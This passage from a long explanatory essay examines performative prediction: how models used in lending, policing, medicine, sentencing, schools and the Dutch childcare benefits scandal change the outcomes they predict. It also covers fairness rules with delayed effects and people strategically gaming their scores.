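Here ε is the sensitivity of the population, meaning the most it can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ measures strong convexity, or how sharply the loss is guaranteed to curve upwards away from the best model. When γ is large, one model fits the data clearly better than its neighbours. β measures smoothness, or how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. When β is small, a slight change in the population barely changes which model fits best. The condition means that people must react to the model weakly enough for each round of retraining to make a smaller correction than the last.

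In the loan example, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. Since ε is 0.4, retraining converges, and each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to the stable point. If the loss also can't change too abruptly with the data, a second theorem guarantees that stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small. In this example, the theorem guarantees that the two models are at most 0.4 apart, and the actual distance is 0.2.

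Without these assumptions, retraining can go on forever. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a back road will be jammed. If it puts the chance of a jam below one half, every driver takes the road and jams it. Otherwise, they all stay away and the road is clear. After a jam, the app retrains and predicts 1, so the road empties. It then retrains on the empty road and predicts 0, so the road jams again. No stable model exists because the drivers' response changes abruptly at one half.

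The condition is hard to check in advance, because a bank can't learn how strongly people react to its model from data on only one model. The theory also assumes that a model always produces the same population, whatever came before it, but a borrower who defaulted under last year's model still has the debt this year. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) covers later work that drops this assumption. It also explains why so many methods aim for stability. An analyst can check that a model is stable using only the data it produced, but checking that it is optimal would require knowing how people would respond to every alternative.

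### Why accuracy can't expose the problem

At a stable point, a bank can carefully compare its predictions with the outcomes and find nothing wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophy paper by King and Mertens, describes self-fulfilling predictions as "errors without error signals".

In one thought experiment, two police captains receive daily predictions of crime hot spots from the same software, but a bug has made the predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, the officers record more crime there, and after a month the software seems to work. The other uses the predictions only to assign unpopular shifts, and leaves the number of officers in each place unchanged. This captain soon notices that the predicted places have no more crime than anywhere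 else, and looks for the fault.

This loop can run even if nobody retrains the software, because the first captain comes to trust it more. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. They also observe that organisations often make the loop worse by separating the analysts who produce predictions from the managers who act on them, so that neither group feels responsible for the result. A controlled study could expose the error, but organisations often turn to prediction because they can't wait for one.

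Accurate medical predictions can lead to harmful treatment decisions. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) consider a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It keeps treating only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

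Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive after six months. Without it, 20 of the fast group survive. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. The new policy of leaving the fast group untreated raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, but 20 more people die within six months. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find in their own calculations that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1 in harmful cases, without any extreme treatment effects.

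Calibration is a better test here. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival survive. In this case only 20% of the fast group now survive, so a careful hospital would notice a mismatch. But a mismatch shows only that something has changed, and a model that saved lives would also produce one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have helped, because either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where this made no difference. If the hospital responds to the mismatch by retraining the model, the new model will predict 20% and the mismatch will disappear.

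Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, anyone who knows the old policy can tell from the change in AUC whether the model did harm. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the researchers recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. They note that guidance from American and European drug regulators concentrates on monitoring predictive performance, which wouldn't catch the radiotherapy case.

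The damage can also grow as medicine improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the hypothetical example of a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, and ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital will have no recent cases to show that it can.

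### Can detention produce the crime it was meant to prevent?

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) apply the same reasoning to courts that use risk tools such as COMPAS. In their fictional example, an 18-year-old on a first drugs charge receives a high risk score, and the judge sends him to prison for five years instead of giving him probation. He joins a gang there for protection, and after his release he kills a man for the gang. The tool correctly classified him as dangerous, but he might never have become dangerous if the judge had given him probation.

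Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's argument holds only if scores affect sentences and prison affects reoffending. For the first condition, they cite the case of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, where the judge mentioned a COMPAS score among the reasons for refusing probation. The court later said it would have passed the same sentence without the scores. They reply that the relevant comparison is with a different score, since a low one might have led to a lighter sentence. This seems right, though it shows only that the score could have affected the sentence.

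The link from prison to reoffending is harder to establish. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than similar people who didn't, and others that found similar effects for short periods of detention before trial. But judges know things about defendants that aren't in the files researchers use, so the people they lock up may have been more likely to reoffend anyway. Courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random allow a better test, because some judges are stricter than others and similar defendants end up in custody or at home largely by luck. Some studies with this design found that custody increases later offending, while others found no effect or a decrease. Custody also prevents some crimes while it lasts, and a full account would have to subtract these from any later increase.

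Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer their argument as a proof of concept, and it succeeds as one. How much it matters depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 50 of 100 high-scoring defendants would reoffend after probation and 55 after prison. If they all go to prison, 55 of the tool's predictions will be correct, 5 of them because of prison. That is a serious harm to those five people and their victims, but most of the correct predictions would also have come true if the defendants had been given probation.

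More subtly, old sentencing habits can create false risk factors. If judges used to imprison people with blue hair more often than others, and prison makes people more likely to reoffend, blue hair will predict reoffending in the historical data even though it has nothing to do with crime. An analyst could detect this by comparing people who got the same sentence, because the link should disappear among them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no risk tool whose developers have made this comparison. The designers of an older score that strongly influenced COMPAS acknowledged that they did not account for the effects of the sentence.

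### Telling people their scores

A score can also change behaviour directly, without anyone else acting on it. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with 566 people who played the borrower in an online game. An investor could send the borrower 10 units of money, which was tripled to 30, and the borrower then chose how much to return. Before choosing, some borrowers learned of a prediction, based on a questionnaire, about whether they would return more than 10.

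Borrowers who heard no prediction paid back 12.15 units on average. Borrowers who learned that the investor had seen an algorithm's favourable prediction paid back 13.45, and those who learned that the investor had seen an unfavourable one paid back 9.13. Much of this shift remained when borrowers knew that the investor had not seen the prediction (13.22 and 10.45). Bauer and Gill think that people took the score as a hint about what others expected of them. An investor who invested despite a bad prediction also gave borrowers an excuse to return less, since they could assume that the investor expected little.

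The effect came mainly from wrong predictions. Borrowers whose survey answers suggested they were inclined to reciprocate returned 13.73 normally, but only 9.49 if the algorithm predicted otherwise and the investor knew. Less generous borrowers returned 9.41 normally and 12.46 after a wrongly favorable prediction. Disclosure therefore hid some mistakes, and the algorithm's measured accuracy was 19% higher than in the group that heard no predictions.

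The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Each unit was worth ten cents, and people with a mortgage have stronger reasons to repay than a stranger's expectations. Borrowers also had to state what they would pay under each possible prediction before they learned the real one, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. The survey question that Bauer and Gill used to decide which predictions were wrong was right only 63% of the time. None of this is a good reason to keep scores secret, because people can't challenge a score they don't know about. An organisation that discloses a score could also explain how often such scores are wrong.

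### Warnings that are meant to fail

Many predictions are useful only if they help someone prevent the predicted outcome, which makes them self-defeating when they work. A school that identifies a student as likely to drop out hopes to keep the student enrolled, and a hospital that flags a patient for extra follow-up care hopes to keep the patient from getting worse.

Wisconsin ran one of the best-known systems of this kind. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state's Dropout Early Warning System operated from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 features to score students in grades 6 to 9. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with a green, yellow or red label beside each name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

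*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of its data and models. The scores sorted students accurately by their risk of dropping out, but the researchers couldn't establish that the system had raised graduation rates.

One likely reason is that a label doesn't help a student unless someone acts on it. The state didn't tell schools how to respond to the scores or systematically record what they did. A teacher who saw a red label might have arranged tutoring, done nothing, or expected less of the student. Without those records, nobody can tell which responses worked. The system's accuracy isn't necessarily a good sign either, because if the warnings had led to effective help for many students with red labels, more of those students would have graduated and the scores would have looked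 less accurate, at least until the next retraining.

The other reason concerns where students drop out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that dropout depends so heavily on students' circumstances that the state could direct help just as well using information about schools and districts, without scoring individual children. In the published version (2025), they say this holds even if the individual predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, school or district data gives equally reliable predictions and is easier to act on.

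This argument is strongest for help that a school provides to everyone, such as smaller classes or more counsellors. It is weaker for expensive one-to-one support, because funding entire schools also pays for students who would have graduated anyway and misses at-risk students at other schools. Warnings about individual students can work for some purposes. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Schools can see these problems and respond within weeks, whereas graduation is years away for a student in grade 6.

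### Forecasting the result of each action

A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by predicting what will happen under each available action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of Covid-19. If a forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, and a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, either forecast may turn out wrong. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few cases with it, whatever the government decides.

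In the earlier loan example, such a forecast would be that 36% of the group will default at the bank's lowest interest rate and 76% at its highest. The bank could then see that its own rates are causing defaults. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want risk tools to give courts one prediction for prison and another for probation. If the two were the same, the judge could be more confident that the sentence wasn't creating the risk. In medicine, Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour models that estimate the outcome with and without treatment.

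The approach works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the action. Bauer and Gill's borrowers changed their behaviour simply because they learned their scores, so a prediction for each of the investor's possible decisions would still have missed part of the effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly point out that a forecast for each interest rate doesn't allow for loan applicants who rearrange their finances to improve their scores.

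It also needs data on similar people who received different treatment. If a court imprisons every high-scoring defendant, it has no record of how any of them would have done on probation, which is the problem of selective labels again. Researchers can run randomised trials, or use past records if they have measured everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, though they can rarely be sure they have. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests an easier, partial remedy: giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, and patients whom doctors treated despite a bad prognosis may not be typical.

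Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can give them a reason to mislead. Suppose an old treatment works for 5% of patients and a new one for 60%, and a doctor will choose whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor will choose the new treatment and the forecaster's expected squared loss will be 0.24. If the forecaster falsely predicts that the new treatment never works, the doctor will choose the old one, and the expected loss will fall to about 0.05 because the old treatment's failure is easy to predict. The lie goes undetected because nobody tries the new treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring methods generally have this weakness. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out, which requires an agreed measure of a good result.

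### Who decides what counts as a good result?

Researchers disagree about whether to counteract the effects of predictions or make use of them. Fybish and Susnjak's review describes two positions set out by Khosrowi. On the "mitigation" view, modellers should anticipate how people will respond to a prediction and correct for it. On the "appraisal" view, they may welcome effects that do good. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because mitigation can throw away benefits and appraisal lets modellers' values shape predictions in ways that make the predictions less credible.

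De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, make the more basic objection that research on performative prediction treats the effects of models as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium. In their view, any model that a public body acts on will change what it measures, so the body has to keep monitoring and adjusting the model. They consider the choice of a model's goal political, and think it belongs to the people with a stake in it rather than to technicians. They would judge a model by whether using it improves on what the organisation was doing before. One of their examples is a system for reducing pretrial detention, which led to a smaller and more equitable jail population than the court's existing rule for setting priorities.

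The loan example supports much of this. Neither the stable prediction of 0.60 nor the optimal one of 0.80 takes into account that only 36% of these borrowers would default at the lowest rate. The bank could fix this by minimising squared loss plus w times the default rate, where w is the importance it gives to avoiding defaults. The best value of p is then 0.8 − w, for any w between 0 and 0.8. With w = 0.2 it is 0.60, and with w = 0.8 it is 0. Because the "best prediction" can be anything from 0 to 0.80 depending on w, p becomes more a way of setting the interest rate than a prediction. The bank cannot work out which w to use from data on borrowers, however much it collects.

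The mathematics is still useful despite this objection, because people can hardly debate what a lender should aim for if they don't know where its current practice leads. In this case, they could calculate the equilibrium and learn in advance that routine retraining will raise defaults from 36% to 60%. Monitoring alone might not reveal this, particularly if the people doing it look mainly at accuracy, which improves at every step.

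## Decisions that change people's circumstances

A high interest rate can make a borrower more likely to default, and the lending decision also affects her long after the loan has ended. Repaying raises her credit score and makes the next loan easier to get, while defaulting lowers it and may leave her in debt. If the bank refuses her, her score hardly changes, but she gets no chance to show that she is reliable. These effects can occur even if she never tries to influence her score.

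*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines whether rules meant to make lending fairer leave a disadvantaged group better off after one round of loans. It finds that the rules can help, but can also leave the group worse off than if the bank had maximised its profit.

### Who gains from a loan

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150, the values that Liu and colleagues used in their simulation. If her chance of repaying is ρ, the expected change in her score is

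75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

which is positive when ρ is above two thirds. The bank's calculation is different. If a default costs it four times what a repayment earns, its expected profit, counted in repaid loans, is

ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4

which is positive only when ρ is above 80%.

The bank therefore turns away applicants with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, although a loan would raise their scores on average. An applicant with a 75% chance would gain about 19 points on average, though one in four such applicants would default and lose 150. The bank would lose money on this group, so it would reject them even without prejudice or bad data. If a default cost the bank ten times what a repayment earns, its cut-off would rise to 91% and it would reject many more people.

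Liu and colleagues consider a bank that needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than a borrower needs for the loan to raise their expected credit score. They prove that such a bank can't lower a group's average score by maximising profit, because it turns down everyone whose score would be expected to fall. Rules that push the bank to lend more can lower the average by extending loans to some of those people.

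### How equal approval can backfire

One such rule, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Suppose 900 applicants come from group B and 100 from group A. In group B, 720 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and 180 have a 50% chance. Group A is poorer. In that group, 20 applicants have a 90% chance, 20 have a 75% chance, and 60 have a 50% chance.

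Without the rule, the bank approves only applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 80% of group B and 20% of group A. Under the rule, its most profitable option is to approve 80% of both groups rather than lend less to group B, because loans to group B bring in most of its profit. As a result, 40 people in group A get loans that they are as likely to default on as to repay.

| Share of group A approved | Average change in group A's scores |
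|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% (best for group A) | +14.3 |
| 50% | +10.5 |
| 78% | 0 |
| 80% (equal approval) | −0.8 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these numbers an outcome curve. It rises as long as the additional loans go to people whose chance of repaying is above two thirds, and then falls. Group A does better than under the bank's own choice if the bank approves 20% to 50% of its members, and worse if it approves more. Above 78%, the group's average score is lower than if nobody in it had received a loan. A small group is especially at risk, because the bank would lose more by lending less to the large group than by lending more to the small one.

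Another rule, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. In this example it would do slightly more harm, since the bank would approve about 85% of group A. In other cases it makes a bank lend more cautiously than the other rule does, and can even make it lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without either rule. Liu and colleagues show that neither rule is better in general.

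They suggest having the bank maximise the group's expected improvement directly, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would add the 20 applicants with a 75% chance. This would cost it about 1% of its profit and give group A the best result in the table, while equal approval costs about 18% and does harm. But the bank would have to know how loans affect people's scores, which is much harder to learn than who repays.

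Equal approval looks better if the bank underestimates how reliably group A repays, because the bank is then already lending the group too little. Lenders are slow to correct such underestimates because of selective labels. Anyone deciding whether to impose the rule would therefore want to know both how much the bank lends and how accurate its estimates are.

Liu and colleagues also tried the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with data on how often people at each score had failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, equal approval led to so much lending that the average score of Black people fell. Equal opportunity left them about as well off as unrestricted lending did. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, the bank lent so cautiously that even equal approval didn't lower their average score.

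The scores are real, but the 75-point gain, the 150-point loss and the idea that a refusal leaves a score unchanged are all assumptions. If refusals lowered scores by 15 points on average, perhaps because some people turned to more expensive lenders, a loan would be the better option for anyone with more than a 60% chance of repaying. The simulation is therefore good evidence that equal approval can backfire, but weak evidence that it would have done so in the American credit market.

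### Several rounds later

A result for one round can reverse over several. An applicant might have a 60% chance of repaying a first loan that lowers her expected score by 15 points. If repaying it makes her finances steadier, her chance of repaying another might rise to 85%. If the bank lends again only to people who repaid, the second round adds about 25 points on average, so her expected gain over both rounds is about 10 points.

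Suppose instead that her chance of repaying stays at 60% if she repays and falls to 40% if she defaults, and that the rule obliges the bank to lend to her again either way. She then loses another 33 points on average on the second loan, for a total loss of 48. The first round is the same in both cases, so a bank that looked only one round ahead couldn't tell them apart.

Later research has found that fairness rules can have both long-term harms and long-term benefits. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding is that imposing fairness in each round of decisions may fail to produce it over the whole period, or may even harm the disadvantaged group. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites work on when affirmative action improves long-run outcomes despite short-term drawbacks. People may also invest more in their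 skills if they expect a fair chance. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) surveys models of hiring, lending and education and concludes that fairness rules can help, harm or make no difference, depending on how people and institutions respond over time.

Details of the rule explain some of the difference. In the lending simulation by Palit and colleagues, one type of lender always began by favouring the group that had started behind. One version of its fairness goal penalised a gap in either direction, so the lender countered any lead that group gained after catching up. Two other versions lacked this two-way penalty. Under those versions, when the aim was equal outcomes, the link between approvals and new applications could enlarge the lead of whichever group was ahead.

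Equality may not last even when a rule achieves it. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups with equal advantages and finds that chance repeatedly opens a gap between them, which then closes. If network effects give one group even a very small advantage, the gap can become permanent. An institution that achieved equal approval rates and then stopped checking could therefore miss the next gap.

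*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that tests for delayed harm. The user chooses an acceptable risk, such as 5%, and the method keeps the chance of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below that level. Given enough data, and under mild assumptions, it will also find a fair model if one exists. A lender would have difficulty getting suitable data, because it can take years to learn how a loan affected someone's finances, and by then the economy may have changed.

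### What a bad credit record does to later work

Losing 150 points from a credit score matters mostly because of the consequences. In some countries employers look at credit records, so a default might keep someone from getting a job as well as a loan. This effect is hard to measure because people who default often have other problems that make it harder to find work.

Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, avoided this problem by using a change in Swedish rules on how long missed payments stay on record, which left some people who had defaulted with the mark for longer than similar people. They estimate that an additional year of bad credit information lowered employment by 3 percentage points and wage earnings by about $1,000. Someone who can't find work because of an old default is more likely to miss the next payment, so the record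 may have helped cause the poor finances it was supposed to predict.

American evidence points the other way. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) compared people whose bankruptcies disappeared from their credit reports after seven years with those whose bankruptcies stayed for ten. Removing the bankruptcy raised credit scores and borrowing but had no meaningful effect on employment or earnings. Perhaps employers care less about a seven-year-old bankruptcy than about a recent missed payment. The Swedish result shows that a bad record can damage someone's working life, but we shouldn't assume that every bad record does.

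### When poorly served users leave

Companies usually train a model to have the lowest average error across all users, and a small group has little influence on an average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled the sampling loop that forms when people also stop using a service that works badly for them. They describe the size of each group as

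users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

where the share who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group join every round, and that the share who leave equals the error rate. A group with 10% errors levels off at 10,000 users, and one with 50% errors at 2,000. The larger group then supplies five times as much data for the next model.

The loop can also separate groups that start out equal. Suppose a service must pick one setting for everyone, and half its users want −1 while half want +1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want, so a setting of 0 gives everyone the same loss. If chance gives the +1 group 60% of the users, the setting with the lowest average loss moves to 0.2. Hashimoto and colleagues assume in this example that the share of each group who stay is e^(−loss), or 53% of the larger group and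 24% of the smaller. The larger group's share of users then grows, which moves the setting closer to +1.

In one simulation with two groups of equal size, the first model was about equally accurate for both. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell sharply after about 300 rounds of retraining.

One proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for an unfavourable mix of users instead of the actual one. The company specifies the smallest share of users that any group might make up. The method then minimises the error under the worst possible reweighting of the data, within a limit that depends on this share. In practice, training ignores examples whose error is below a cut-off and counts each of the others by the square of its excess. An error that is 2 above the cut-off counts four times as much as one that is 1 above it. The company doesn't need to know who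 belongs to which group, which helps because speech and text services rarely record this.

In the simulation, the method kept accuracy for the group at risk at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested it on text autocomplete, using tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They had 1,000 online workers retype ten tweets each using one of the autocomplete systems. Among people typing African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly among people typing Standard American English.

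In this experiment, the researchers asked the workers whether they would continue and then simulated the effect over time, so nobody actually left. The workers also typed assigned tweets, and people may be less patient with a system that handles their own dialect badly.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions. It protects the people for whom the model makes the largest errors, who may not be those who have suffered discrimination. An attacker could also exploit it by submitting false data, because an attacker's unusual data can look very much like a neglected minority's.

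### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. The benefits office, a division of the tax authority, pays parents in advance and checks their claims later, so parents can have to repay money they have already spent. From about 2011, the office focused increasingly on fraud. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews, 2024) reports that the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

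*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority, examines the risk model that the benefits office used from 2013. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared new applications, and changes to existing ones, with those examples on several dozen features, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre. It then gave each a score from 0 to 1. Every month, staff received the 100 highest-scoring cases to check by hand, though in another statement the office said they checked, in principle, every case above 0.8. Staff couldn't see why a case had scored highly. During the check, the office could withhold the payment and ask the parent for documents.

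One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it got a higher score, but not a high one unless they had other risk factors. The investigators found that the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, although press reports often describe dual nationality as a factor. The confusion is understandable because the office also kept old records of second nationalities, which covered more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Separately, staff used nationality when they searched for organised fraud.

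The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found all three practices unlawful and ruled that the model's nationality feature and the fraud searches were discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed a €2.75 million fine on the finance minister.

Poor families also got high scores. RTL Nieuws reported that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes under €20,000, as summarised in DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

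#### The model, the law and the officials

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines racial profiling in the model's design, and Amnesty attributes the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the model. This seems too strong, because the model selected cases for a check and an official then decided whether the parent was entitled to the money. At 100 cases a month, staff would have checked only 8,400 between 2013 and 2019, though the number would be higher if they did check every case that scored above 0.8. Parents could also come under suspicion without a high score, because a separate team looked for organised fraud, often by investigating childcare organisations.

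The law and the way officials and judges applied it explain much of what happened to parents after a check. In 2017, the national ombudsman concluded that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh. According to btw.media's summary, a 2024 parliamentary inquiry described a connected system in which politicians demanded tougher enforcement, the laws left agencies little discretion, officials treated signals as grounds for suspicion, and courts let harsh outcomes stand. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority accused the Council of State, which had upheld decisions against parents, of discrimination.

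The model affected which parents were harmed, but the rules did more to determine how badly. If the office had chosen cases at random under the same rules, selected parents could still have faced ruinous debts, but the burden would have fallen more evenly on Dutch and foreign families. If it had kept the model but applied milder rules, foreign and poor parents would still have faced more checks, but a check would usually have meant only a delay and some paperwork.

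#### Did retraining close a loop?

The office regularly retrained the model on new examples of correct and incorrect applications. This created a feedback loop if those examples came mainly from cases the model had selected, but it is unclear from the regulator's description of the training where they came from.

The office dropped the nationality feature in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. It explained that better public information and an improved application form had reduced mistakes. This is some evidence against a runaway loop, which would have made the feature seem more useful over time. But the model could still have learned to treat foreign parents differently through other features that correlate with nationality.

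Earlier suspicions may also have entered the scores more directly. The tax authority kept secret blacklists of people it suspected of fraud, partly based on unsubstantiated tips, and those listed could not find out why. A press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database reports that being on a blacklist raised a parent's childcare risk score. If so, one suspicion could lead to another even if the model was never retrained.

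#### Compensation

The harm extended to children. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by an affected parent's children, according to parliamentary questions (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

By mid-2026 the government had completed nearly all full assessments of parents' cases and applications for help with debts, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). Many parents are still waiting for additional damages. They can apply through an online portal, which may produce an offer within a month, or tell their story to the foundation SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose SGH, according to *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026).

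SGH completes about 300 cases a month but would need to complete at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). The minister responsible has set up a task force to speed up the work. In October 2026, the government also sent parliament a bill that would clarify the steps, deadlines and support available to parents (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

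The finance ministry has also mistakenly compensated parents who weren't victims. The newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that at least 20,000 such parents had each received €30,000 or more. The ministry won't reclaim the money, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about these payments, which contributed to delays in helping the real victims. Even if the government meets its target, a parent whom the office wrongly accused in 2013 could wait fourteen years, until the end of 2027, for an offer of full damages.

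## How people respond to being scored

Parents in the Dutch benefits scandal had little chance to adjust their applications to the risk model, since even the staff couldn't see why a case had scored highly. Borrowers, students and job applicants often have a better idea of what improves their scores, and some change their behaviour or their records accordingly. This strategic response may make someone a better borrower or student, or only make them look like one.

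### A game in two moves

In 2016 Hardt and colleagues gave this problem a standard form called strategic classification. The institution first publishes a rule. Each person then changes their features if they would gain more from a better decision than they would give up to make the change. An institution that expects this should choose its rule with these responses in mind.

Suppose everyone with a credit score of 600 or more would repay a loan, and nobody below 600 would. A loan is worth £500 to each applicant. Anyone can raise their score for £10 a point without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank sets its threshold at 600, everyone who starts at 550 or above will get a loan, and those of them who started below 600 will default.

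The bank can stop this by raising the threshold to 650. Someone who starts at 590 would then have to spend £600 to get a loan worth £500, so they won't try. The bank's decisions are accurate again, but a borrower who starts at 610 now has to spend £400 to get a loan she was already qualified for. Unqualified applicants pay nothing, so qualified people who start between 600 and 650 pay the whole cost of preventing gaming.

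Researchers call this cost the social burden or social cost. Milli and colleagues (2019) found that the better an institution protects itself against gaming, the higher the cost to qualified people. A threshold of 625 would halve the maximum a qualified borrower has to spend, but it would also let in unqualified applicants who start between 575 and 600. A bank that counts only its own losses has no reason to choose that threshold.

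### Unequal costs, and a subsidy that backfires

Suppose members of group A can raise their scores for £10 a point, but members of group B have to pay £20, perhaps because they have less time or can't afford good advice. It isn't worthwhile for anyone in group B to raise their score by more than 25 points, so with the threshold at 650, the bank rejects everyone in the group who starts between 600 and 625, although they would all repay.

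Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, prove a more general version of this. If two people have identical features, and the rule uses a feature that one of them can game with less effort, the other needs more effort to turn a refusal into an approval. A bank can therefore treat the two records the same way and still disadvantage one applicant.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan warned in 2019 that subsidising gaming for the group with higher costs can backfire. Suppose most applicants are in group B, so the bank sets its threshold at 625 to avoid turning away the group's good borrowers. A charity then pays part of the group's costs, reducing them to £12.50 a point. Unqualified members could now reach 625, so the bank raises the threshold to 640.

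| Starting score in group B | Cost of a loan before the subsidy | Cost after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | £500 | £500 |
| 610 | £300 | £375 |
| 620 | £100 | £250 |
| 630 | £0 | £125 |
| 640 | £0 | £0 |

No additional members of group B get loans, and most of its qualified members who start below 640 pay more than before. Group A's borrowers also pay more. Someone who starts at 610, for example, now has to spend £300 instead of £150. The bank gains because fewer unqualified members of group A get loans. The subsidy would have helped group B's borrowers if the threshold had stayed at 625, so anyone planning a subsidy needs to predict how the bank will react.

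### Gaming or improvement?

In these examples, a higher score never makes anyone more likely to repay. But a student who wants a better exam mark can learn mathematics or pay a coach to teach her how to guess well on multiple-choice questions. Both may raise her mark, but only the first makes her better at mathematics. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a family buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books in a household to predict how well a student will do. This changes the prediction whether or not anyone reads them.

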